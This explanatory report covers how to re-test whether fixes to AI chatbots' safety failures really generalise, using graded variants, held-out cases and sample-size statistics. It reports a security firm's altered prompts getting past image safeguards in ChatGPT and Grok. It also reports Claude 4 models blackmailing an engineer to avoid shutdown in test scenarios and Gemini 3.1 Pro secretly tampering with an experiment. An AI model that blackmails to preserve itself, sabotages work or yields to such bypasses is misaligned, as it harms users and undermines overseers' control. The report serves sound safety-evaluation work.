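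The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. In late August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72, on child abuse image-generators, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. A British tester without a specific authorisation should assume that no defence applies. An outsider therefore can't lawfully check whether Grok would again make an image like the one of the two young girls. The nearest lawful test, using a consenting adult's photograph, would reveal little about how Grok treats photographs of children.

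## How can a tester tell a general change from a patch for known prompts?

Repeating an incident exactly shows only whether the product still fails in that case. A company can pass such a test with a very narrow fix, because it usually already knows from a complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper which wording caused the failure. To find out whether the fix covers anything else, a tester has to vary the conditions.

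### How a fix ends up narrow

The quickest fix is a filter that blocks the reported phrase, which an engineer can add within hours. It leaves every other answer unchanged, so it does nothing when a user words the same request differently. Filtering a whole topic catches more wordings, but only when the conversation makes the topic clear, and a suicidal teenager may never use the word "suicide". In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, Frances (2026) interviewed two software specialists, Monperrus and Stenqvist, who point out that a chatbot can avoid every banned phrase and still agree with a user's paranoid beliefs. They are building a testing product and had no results to show, but they are surely right that a list of phrases cannot catch a harmful way of relating to someone.

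Retraining can also produce a narrow change. In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, when tested in fictional workplace scenarios, would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this out. Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but it still misbehaved in 15% of test runs, down from 22%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

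Training on near-copies of that test lowered misbehaviour on the test itself but not in a separate set of checks covering other situations, so a tester who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. (The two models differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap.) Training on conversations in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas lowered misbehaviour on the test just as far with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better on the broader checks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly reports that training a model on documents meant to shape its values changed its behaviour in tests close to those documents,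 but that the effect faded in tests further away.

Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on the failing cases when the problem is narrow, such as a single trick for getting past the safeguards. A narrow fix is a mistake when the reported prompt was one instance of a wider problem, and the company can only find out whether it was by testing other cases.

### Two fixes that missed close variants

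In June 2026 the BBC reported on a prompt that internet users were sharing because it made ChatGPT draw something funny. Mindgard, a British AI security firm, found that a slightly altered version produced gruesome and sometimes sexualised pictures, although the prompt named no subject. According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), Mindgard told OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. An attempt to block the prompt followed, but the researchers easily got round it. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", but further small changes to the prompt still got round them. Mindgard had earlier shown that ChatGPT could put real people's faces into nude images. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but the researchers found another method.

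Some variants still worked after OpenAI's change, so the change was not general. The safeguards may have made such pictures much rarer, but the news reports give no failure rates to check this against. Blocking certain requests was poorly suited to this fault because the requests that produced these pictures looked innocent. A program that examined finished pictures would have had a better chance of catching them, whatever the user typed.

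Trying a variant only once or twice can also mislead. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that Mindgard had used the same prompt to get similar pictures from Grok. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

In January 2026 The Guardian asked Google for the normal range for liver blood tests. Google's AI Overview, the computer-written summary at the top of its search results, gave plenty of numbers but took no account of the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that someone with serious liver disease might conclude that their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment. Google then removed the overviews for two wordings of the question, but people who typed "lft reference range" still got one, according to The Independent's *Google removes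 multiple AI health summaries*. LFT stands for liver function test, and a patient who wasn't trying to get round the fix might well type that phrase when copying the heading from a lab report.

Two days after The Guardian reported the removals, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that the two original searches no longer produced an overview. A tester who tried only those two would have recorded a complete success. Google said it was reviewing the reworded searches, and their overviews soon disappeared too, apparently. Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries* mentions that TechCrunch got no overviews when it tried the searches shortly afterwards, apparently including the reworded ones. Google still offered to answer in its separate AI Mode, and the top result was often The Guardian's article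 about the removal. Once a newspaper has printed a variant, it is as well known as the original, so it no longer helps a tester tell a general change from a patch.

Google did not accept that the fault was general. It said its clinicians had found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". Overviews continued to appear on other health topics that experts had criticised, including cancer and mental health, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removals but warned that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading summary. In November 2026 the charity, now called Liver UK, joined other health charities in asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information (Liver UK, 2026).

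### A graded test

A tester can find out how far a fix extends by starting with the original case and then trying cases that differ from it more at each stage. The table uses the invented case of the 15-year-old girl and her goodbye letter.

| Grade | What the tester tries | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | The girl's conversation, reproduced as closely as possible | The product no longer fails in this case, possibly because the company has blocked its wording |
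| Rewordings | The same requests in other words, with slang, spelling mistakes or in Spanish | The fix does not depend on particular phrases |
| New setting | A widower who wants help with last letters to his sons; a student drafting a farewell post for an online gaming group | The fix covers the danger and not just teenage girls and their mothers |
| Ordinary pressure | The user asks again, pleads, or claims to have been joking | The fix holds up against what real users do when a chatbot refuses |
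| Held-out cases | New cases of all these kinds, which the company has not seen | The company did not get the earlier results by tuning the product to the test |

The tester should report each grade separately, because where the product starts to fail suggests what the company did. If it passes the original case but fails the rewordings, as Google's search engine did, somebody has probably blocked a phrase. If it passes the rewordings but helps the widower, the change probably covers distressed teenagers but not goodbye letters. Even if it passes every grade, the tester has evidence only about this danger, and none about eating disorders or drugs.

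A tester should also run the variants on the old version, if she can. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 harmful requests that eight freely available models had answered when they should have refused. They had another language model write a set of 19 variants of each request, using paraphrases, translations and changes to punctuation, capitals or spelling. Before any fix, the four models they studied most closely already refused between 18% and 40% of the requests in these sets. A tester who tried only the repaired model might wrongly credit the fix with those refusals.

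Moving a prompt to a new setting takes more judgement than rewording it, because the danger has to stay the same while everything else changes. If a widower in the new prompt sounds only tired, for example, a helpful answer may be harmless. A clinician who does not know how the product responded should confirm that each case is as serious as the original.

### Ordinary pressure and expert attack

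A test that ends at the first refusal misses what happens when users persist, as many do. They repeat the question, say please, get annoyed, or explain that it was only a joke. Monperrus and Stenqvist expect chatbots to become more accommodating as a user pushes back against safety messages. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate included excuses such as homework, ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers rose from 41% to 82%.

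In the invented case, the tester could allow the girl three further messages after a refusal and score the whole exchange. A claim that she was joking needs particular care, because it is sometimes true and a chatbot that refuses to believe it may seem insulting. But a frightened teenager could easily say it when it is false, so a good answer would accept the claim politely and still decline to write the letter.

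The tester should choose the kinds of pressure to apply from what users did in the original transcript or similar ones, and should leave out anything that needs technical knowledge, such as hiding a request in code, running thousands of automated attempts, or studying how a filter works to get past it. An expert attacker may do these things, but a distressed girl does not. The boundary between expert and ordinary behaviour is not always clear. Mindgard's researchers are experts, but they had slightly altered a prompt that ordinary people were already sharing and changing for fun, so a user with no bad intentions could have come across something similar.

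Both kinds of test are useful, but a figure that combines them is close to meaningless. Suppose a tester makes 100 ordinary attempts and 100 expert ones. The old version fails in 40 of the ordinary attempts and 60 of the expert ones, and the new version fails in 4 and 60. Ordinary users are now a tenth as likely to encounter the harm, and experts are as likely to cause it as before, but the combined failure rate shows only a fall from 50% to 32%. The tester could also raise or lower the combined rate by changing the number of expert attempts.

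Another reason expert attacks are a poor measure of a fix is that they nearly always work. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that such techniques had overridden the safeguards of every system it tested, as IBTimes UK noted in its coverage of the Mindgard pictures. If a fix had to resist every attack, every fix would fail, and the re-test would not distinguish good fixes from bad ones. The success rate of expert attacks matters most when the likely culprit is determined, such as someone who wants nude images of a classmate.

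### Held-out cases

A company can tune its product to any test it has seen, even without meaning to, because its engineers will work on the examples they have. A tester can rule this out only by using cases the engineers have not seen, like the new photographs that the auditors of face-analysis software collected.

New cases are not enough if they resemble the known ones too closely. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples similar in structure to the blackmail test, so another dilemma on the same pattern would probably have given the same misleadingly good result. Only quite different situations revealed the remaining problem. The researcher should therefore hold back whole settings as well as individual wordings. If the company knows about the girl and the widower, the held-out set might include a soldier, a new mother and a conversation in Polish.

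Entering a held-out case into a company's product may also reveal it to the company, so each case is most useful the first time, and the tester needs new ones after each major update. A fixed recipe makes these easier to produce. The tester can publish the recipe and a few samples, so that the company knows what kind of behaviour the test requires, and generate new cases from the recipe for each round.

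### Varying the user: SIM-VAIL

The most developed method for varying the user is SIM-VAIL, a system of simulated patients published in *Nature Medicine*. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user one of five psychological vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment (here, a strong fear of abandonment). Each user also had one of six aims: to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, offer reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something, become a substitute for other people, play down symptoms, support a risky action, or treat suffering as admirable. Every combination was used, which gave 30 types of user. Each type talked three times to each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810 conversations.

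In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, one AI model played the user and another scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful), as well as on 12 more specific scales. According to the supplement, the simulated users were told to speak naturally, never reveal their aim and never ask for explicit methods of self-harm or violence. For instance, the depressed user who plays down symptoms mentions serious distress, calls it stress and invites the chatbot to agree that nothing is wrong. This is much closer to the pressure an ordinary user might apply than to an expert attack, although the simulated users were also told to steer the chatbot towards a failure.

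Scores were worst for users with mania or psychosis and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Even with obsessive-compulsive users, though, the chatbots did noticeably worse when the user wanted to depend on them or wanted help with something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Some models behaved much the same with everyone, while others, including GPT-5, varied a good deal with the type of user. If a company fixed such a model's responses to depressed users and tested only those, it might not notice that the responses to manic users were as bad as before.

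Scores also rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. To find out why, the researchers took the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation and replaced it with a safer one. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average than in the unaltered conversation. This is a small improvement, but it suggests that one bad reply makes the next more likely. A fix that works early in a conversation could therefore prevent later failures that it does not address directly, and a tester would see this only by letting the conversation run.

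A tester can send the same 30 simulated users to the old version and the new one and see where the scores changed. Small changes in score are weak evidence, however. When 27 doctors rated a sample of the exchanges, their ratings correlated with the AI scorer's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and two doctors rating the same exchange agreed even less (0.41). The score also depends on which models play the simulated users and the scorer. Claude models had played both roles, so the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in those roles. Sonnet's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, which is still low but nearly twice the original, even though the model under test had not changed.

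One of the paper's peer reviewers objected to its ten-turn limit and its use of the API, so a company that re-tests its app this way should run longer conversations in the app itself.

The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns that the findings don't estimate how often concerning exchanges happen in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to cause them. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because 30 simulated users can't represent everyone who talks to a chatbot about their mental health. The phrase is easy to misread as a minimum rate for the public. The limited range of users may hide some failures, but the deliberate steering produces others, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

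### Harmless look-alikes

A product that refuses everything passes all five grades. To catch this, the tester needs cases that resemble the dangerous ones but call for an ordinary, helpful answer, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did when it used prompts about ADHD to catch unnecessary referrals. For the invented case, the researcher could add one case in which a girl wants to write a goodbye letter to a friend moving abroad, and another in which a girl is angry with her mother about a phone.

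Canesse and colleagues measured how badly a fix can perform on such cases. For each harmful request, they added ten harmless ones, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words. They then applied four repair methods that alter a model's internal signals while it runs. These are the results for Gemma 4B, a small model from Google.

| Repair method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes answered |
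|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% |

A tester has to include harmless requests to see the difference between AST and AdaSteer, which look equally good on harmful ones. AST pushes the model towards refusal on every request, and it left Gemma answering barely a quarter of the harmless questions. AdaSteer adjusts the push according to how harmful the request appears, and Gemma still answered most of them. A general test of ability doesn't reliably reveal this kind of damage. On a small Llama model, CAST lowered the score on a standard general-knowledge exam by less than a tenth of a point, but the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model answered fell from 97% to 71%. These were experimental repairs to small models, so the results are weak evidence about the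 fixes that large companies make.

Counting refusals is too crude a test for conversations about mental health, because some of the right answers are neither refusals nor referrals. Another of SIM-VAIL's peer reviewers noted that acknowledging a patient's feelings, and reassuring them that unusual experiences are common, are basic to good therapy for psychosis. The harm comes from endorsing the delusion. A company could lower its chatbot's score for endorsing delusions by making it cold towards anyone who mentions a strange experience. The control cases should therefore include people in real but moderate distress, for whom warmth is the correct response, and the tester should score how well the chatbot helps them as well as whether it avoids harm.

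### The objection that something will always fail

A company might reasonably complain that a tester who keeps inventing variants will eventually find a failure. If a product fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is about 18% in 20 independent attempts and 95% in 300. A hostile tester could try 300 variants and publish the worst result.

After Anthropic had made progress in reducing blackmail, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for other misconduct in simulated workplaces (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and no other model did so more than once. But the researchers had developed the scenario by trying versions of it on particular models, including Gemini, and they caution that another model's low rate may only mean that they hadn't found the version most likely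 to make it fail. This kind of search is a good way to discover new dangers, but it can't show whether a fix has lowered the rate of a known one.

The researcher can answer the company's complaint by settling the test before running it. She writes down the cases, the number of runs, the scoring rules and the acceptance threshold, which is the result she will accept as showing that the fix is sufficient. She might decide that the new version must never write the goodbye letter, may discourage the girl from talking to her mother in at most 2% of runs, and must give ordinary help in at least 95% of the harmless cases. She then leaves a dated copy with someone independent. While drafting the cases, she may try them on the old version but not on the new one. Otherwise she will end up choosing variants she already knows will fail.

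If the tester finds a different failure during the test, she should publish it as a new finding and include it in the next test, but not count it in this test's result. The rule also applies to the company, which can't dismiss an awkward case as unfair once the result is in, or claim that 10% was acceptable all along.

A test fixed in advance can still be unfair, because a tester can write 50 absurdly hard cases or a company can write 50 easy ones. It is harder to skew the test either way with a recipe like that of Canesse and colleagues, who gave every failure the same numbers of paraphrases, translations and harmless neighbours. The researcher can also show the company the recipe and the threshold before she starts and ask for objections, while keeping the held-out cases private.

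## How many runs does it take to show that behaviour has changed?

Ten runs are usually far too few to show that behaviour has changed. An unfixed chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations will still give none in ten conversations about 90% of the time. The simplest way to calculate the number of runs in advance is to treat each run as a pass or a failure and assume that no run affects another.

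### When nothing goes wrong

If a product fails in a share p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a 1% failure rate, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees 300 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This means that if the rate were 1% or more, 300 clean runs would occur less than one time in twenty.

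To find the limit for any number of runs, set the chance of a perfect result at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. With few runs, the rule slightly overstates the limit, so the table gives exact figures.

| Clean runs, with no failures | The failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
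| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

In *Fake Friend*, 24 prompts produced no harmful responses in 20 attempts each. Any one of them could still produce one up to 14% of the time.

A test with a failure can still support the same claim, but it needs more runs. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. The longer test is less likely to reject a good product. A product that fails in 0.2% of runs has a 55% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure, but a 93% chance of failing no more than three times in 773.

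The rule also requires knowing how many times the product could have failed. A failure rate can't be calculated from Waymo's months without citations, because the company has not said how many stopped school buses its cars encountered.

### Comparing the old version with the new

To show that behaviour has changed, the tester has to compare the failure rates of the old and new versions, and both rates are uncertain. A series of clean results from the new version isn't enough. If the old version failed in 0.5% of runs, it would still get through 300 runs without a failure about 22% of the time.

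The usual measure of that uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured rate tends to fall from the true one. For the gap between two rates, with n runs on each version, it is

standard error = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

By convention, a tester reports a change only if the gap is at least 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the true gap were exactly 1.96, she would miss it half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, she needs a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

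n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 1%, the top of the fraction is 0.0475 + 0.0099 = 0.0574 and the bottom is 0.04² = 0.0016. The fraction is therefore about 35.9, and multiplying it by 7.85 gives about 280 runs on each version. The tester should expect about 14 failures from the old version and three from the new one. With counts that small, the formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed, and a more cautious version gives about 330.

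| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 5% | 1% | 280 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

It takes far more runs to detect that a rare failure has become half as frequent than to detect the same change in a common one. If the number of runs is chosen to give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the tester will still miss one in five. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 380 runs on each version of the system when the failure rate falls from 5% to 1%.

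The same number of runs can detect a smaller change if they cover many different cases instead of repeating a few. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. Repetition reduces only the second kind. In the paper's example of a test with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Using ten times as many different questions would lower it to about 4.

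Scoring mistakes also distort the measured failure rate. *Noisy but Valid*, a 2026 paper on certifying models with imperfect AI judges, corrects for them using two figures: the share of real failures that the judge catches and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. If the true failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, the measured rate will fall from 6.4% to 2.9%. The measured drop is 3.5 percentage points instead of 4, but failures appear to have fallen by 55% instead of 80%. A tester can estimate both figures by checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, including answers that it passed.

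### Re-running only the failures

Companies often test a fix on the prompts that went wrong, but this can make a useless fix look highly effective.

Suppose each of 1,000 prompts makes a chatbot fail 10% of the time. In the first round, about 100 of them fail. The company announces a fix that does nothing and re-runs those 100. Each still has a 10% chance of failing, so about 10 do, which looks like a 90% improvement. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because the company re-ran only the prompts that had failed, and those failures were partly due to chance, so most of them did not recur.

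Real prompts differ in how often they fail, which makes the false improvement smaller. Suppose 900 of the prompts fail 5% of the time and the other 100 fail 55% of the time. The first round again produces about 100 failures, 45 from the larger group and 55 from the smaller. When the company re-runs the failed prompts on the unchanged chatbot, about 2 of the 45 and 30 of the 55 fail again. The total falls from 100 to 32, an apparent improvement of 68%.

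The remedy is to re-run the same 100 prompts on the old version too. If the old version fails on 32 and the new one on 16, the fix has halved the failure rate on these prompts. Without the control run, the company would have reported a fall of 84%. OpenAI's comparison after the Government Accountability Office's tests in November 2026 started from requests that had already produced worrying answers. Unless OpenAI also re-ran the older models, some of the improvement it reported for GPT-6 Astra may have come from this effect.

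If the old version no longer exists, the tester can run all 1,000 prompts on a similar product that nobody has fixed, then rerun the prompts it failed. Suppose its failures drop from 100 to 35, while the fixed product's drop from 100 to 12. The fair comparison is then between 12 and 35. This works only if the two products' failures are spread over the prompts in a similar way, so it is less reliable than running the old version.

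Selection can also mislead when a researcher picks a topic instead of a prompt. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained small open models on harmful medical advice to see what else about them would change. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and self-interest was among those that shifted most, by about 18 points. When Kaplan tested it again with new questions, the shift was 12 points. The first estimate was imprecise enough that the two results are compatible, but some shrinkage is normal when a researcher follows up the biggest effect.

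Kaplan also asked every model every question twice to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. Across 40 set-ups, the two rounds of questions on self-interest typically differed by about three points. In two of the 40, the difference was large enough to be mistaken for a real change, as expected with a 5% error rate. A tester can likewise run the old version twice before looking at the new one.

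A control run removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of choosing prompts that the old version is especially likely to fail. In the example of the 1,000 mixed prompts, the new version might have just as many weak spots in different places. On the 100 selected prompts, the old version would then fail 32 times and the new one about ten, although both fail 10% of the time overall. OpenAI built some of its tests for GPT-5.5 around cases that its existing models had not handled ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Such tests are useful for checking whether known weaknesses remain, but to find out whether new ones have replaced them, a tester needs fresh cases chosen without looking at either version's failures.

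### The same prompts before and after

When both versions answer the same prompts, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Only the prompts whose result flips give evidence of a change in either direction. If nothing has changed, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. If b prompts flip from pass to fail and c flip from fail to pass, the tester calculates the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly.

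Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model have damaged it. They note that flips happen even when nobody has altered the model, so flips are evidence of damage only if more answers get worse than get better. In a typical case, ignoring the pairing would make the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. They recommend dropping examples that are unlikely to flip to save money, but in a re-test, a prompt that has always passed may reveal a new fault.

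#### The 201 crisis prompts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on the same 201 crisis prompts before and after the launch of its teen mode, but published only the totals. The simplest analysis treats the two rounds as independent samples.

The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% (66 of 201) to 23% (46 of 201). Across both rounds, 28% of answers named one, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.28 × 0.72 × 2/201), or about 4.5 points, and the 10-point fall is 2.2 standard errors. If the behaviour had not changed, a gap this large would arise about 2.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

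The share of answers with any resource fell from 77% to 74%, or from about 155 answers to 149. That is only 0.7 standard errors, and a gap at least as large would arise by chance nearly half the time if behaviour hadn't changed. But the result doesn't rule out a serious decline, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 5.

A paired analysis could make the hotline result much stronger or somewhat weaker, depending on how many prompts changed in each direction. The totals show only that 20 more prompts lost a hotline than gained one.

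| Prompts that lost a hotline | Prompts that gained one | Chance of so uneven a split if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 in a million |
| 51 | 31 | 4% |
| 66 | 46 | 7% |

The middle row shows roughly what would happen if a prompt's answer in July did not help predict its answer in September. The last row shows the most extreme case that the totals allow. For the share with any resource, the paired test would detect a change only if exactly six prompts had flipped, all in the same direction, which is very unlikely with a chatbot whose answers vary.

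The paired analysis would require the Youth AI Safety Institute to publish each prompt's result in both rounds, with its topic and the account that sent it. Running each prompt several times per round would show how often results change even when the system hasn't. Using several accounts in each round would also help. The institute used different accounts before and after the launch, with memory switched on, so anything peculiar to one account could have affected many answers.

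#### Why 201 prompts may count for fewer

Prompts on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if one change to ChatGPT's instructions removed the hotlines from its answers about depression, the failures on dozens of prompts had a single cause.

A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of prompts in each group and r measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose the 201 prompts fell into a dozen topics of about 17 each, and r were only 0.1. The divisor would be 2.6, so the prompts would count as about 77 independent ones. The 10-point fall in hotlines would be only 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 17% of the time.

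The tester doesn't need the correction if she only wants to know whether ChatGPT now treats these 201 prompts differently, because the topics are part of the test. She does need it if she wants to say something about teenagers' crises in general, including topics that nobody tested, because the number of topics then matters a good deal. Miller found that grouping made the standard error three times as large on one reading test, in which many questions concern the same passage. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and counted them as one question. A tester with 20 wordings of the goodbye-letter request should also count them as one.

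Comparing more measures also makes a false positive more likely. The institute compared the 201 answers on six measures. If the six were independent and nothing had changed, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one looked significant. The software library *evalci* (2026) can apply Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The fall in hotlines is not significant after this correction if all six measures count equally. If the institute had named hotlines in advance as its main measure, the original 2.6% would need no correction.

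The drop in hotlines in answers about depression remains statistically significant after any reasonable correction for the number of comparisons. The institute did not publish the number of prompts on each topic, but shares that round to 63% and 3% require at least 30 prompts, with 19 answers including a hotline before and one after. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a million tries. The evidence that hotlines became rarer in answers about depression is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they became rarer overall, although it does not identify the cause.

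### Setting the acceptance threshold

A fix can really improve a system's behaviour and still not be good enough. If a chatbot used to help 5% of suicidal users write a goodbye letter and now helps 1%, few people would accept the result. The acceptable failure rate should depend on how bad one failure is, whether the harm is reversible, and how many people will use the product in similar conditions.

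The Youth AI Safety Institute requires ChatGPT to detect at least 95% of the crises that involve its most severe harms. ChatGPT missed that threshold for suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. A demanding threshold makes sense here, but a system that only just met it would still leave one crisis in twenty without a referral.

When a system has many users, even a small rate can mean a large number of people. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a 2026 paper on testing with repeated prompts, calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly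 users, so if that share has stayed the same, it amounts to more than 1.5 million people a week.

| Share of these people who get a dangerous answer | People affected each week | Clean runs needed to show that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1.5 million | 1 | 4.5 million |

These figures are not forecasts, because test prompts are usually harder than ordinary conversations and a rate measured on them may be much higher than the rate among users. But they show why a company cannot rely on 300 clean runs for a failure that might kill someone. It also has to add and test protection that does not depend on the model behaving well every time, such as a separate filter or trained staff.

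In the invented case, the researcher wanted a chatbot that would never write the goodbye letter. No test can show that it never will, so she has to choose an acceptably low rate of writing it and work out which test results would count as a pass.

| Behaviour | Acceptance threshold | Runs | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the goodbye letter | Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 0 |
| Discourages the girl from talking to her mother | Below 2% | 500 | 4 |
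| Refuses ordinary help in a harmless case | Below 5% | 200 | 4 |

Four failures in 500 is a rate of 0.8%, well under the 2% threshold. The margin is needed because a product with a true failure rate of 2% would sometimes fail less often in a test by chance. With five failures, the researcher could no longer rule out 2% at 95% confidence.

Three thousand conversations of 500 messages each would be slow and expensive. She could start most of the runs from saved points late in the conversation, where the letter is most likely. But she should then report the result as a failure rate from those points, not for the conversation as a whole.

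### Starting again after a failure

Suppose the new chatbot writes the letter on run 150, and the company patches it and asks the researcher to restart the count. If she agrees after every failure, even a product that never improves will probably pass eventually. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 4.9% chance of 300 clean runs in a single attempt, but a 63% chance of at least one such success in 20 attempts.

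Engineers who test safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, have studied this problem for decades. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997. Under this rule, testers keep the failure in the record after a fix, and assume that the fix has not changed the software's reliability.

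Littlewood and Wright begin by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After n demands (occasions on which the software has to act) without a failure, the chance that the next m will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 such demands, the chance of no failure in the next 46 is 4,603/4,649, or about 99%. If the software fails once, reaching the same confidence takes 9,229 demands in total. Even if the failure came on the last of the first 4,602 demands, the engineers would have to run another 4,627, slightly more than if they had started afresh.

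Treating every failure rate as equally likely is convenient but hard to justify. Salako and Muhammad instead ask the assessor to commit to only a few broad beliefs about the failure rate, and then take the worst case that fits them. Under one set of beliefs, the software needs 46,861 demands with no failures, or 52,320 with one. Under some other sets, no number of failure-free demands is enough after a single failure.

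Assuming that nothing has changed is reasonable when nobody has checked the fix. A company that has found and removed the fault could fairly object that this assumption ignores good evidence. If it has run both versions in the same conditions and the new one fails much less often, it has direct evidence of a change, and the researcher no longer needs the assumption. She should still keep the earlier failure in the published record and use new cases for the next attempt.

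Software engineers also warn against treating correlated test runs as independent. Salako (2022) writes in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". Chatbot runs that share an account, a memory or a simulated user are likely to be correlated.

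### Failures too rare to sample

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour almost impossible to see in testing will still occur after release, because the public uses the models so extensively. Researchers have several ways to estimate how often such behaviour occurs without millions of runs, but most need more access to the model than an outsider has.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to produce the harm, instead of recording only whether it did. A prompt that gets a safe answer every time in a small test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. The paper then uses the riskiest prompts in the test to project how much riskier the worst prompt would be in a larger set.

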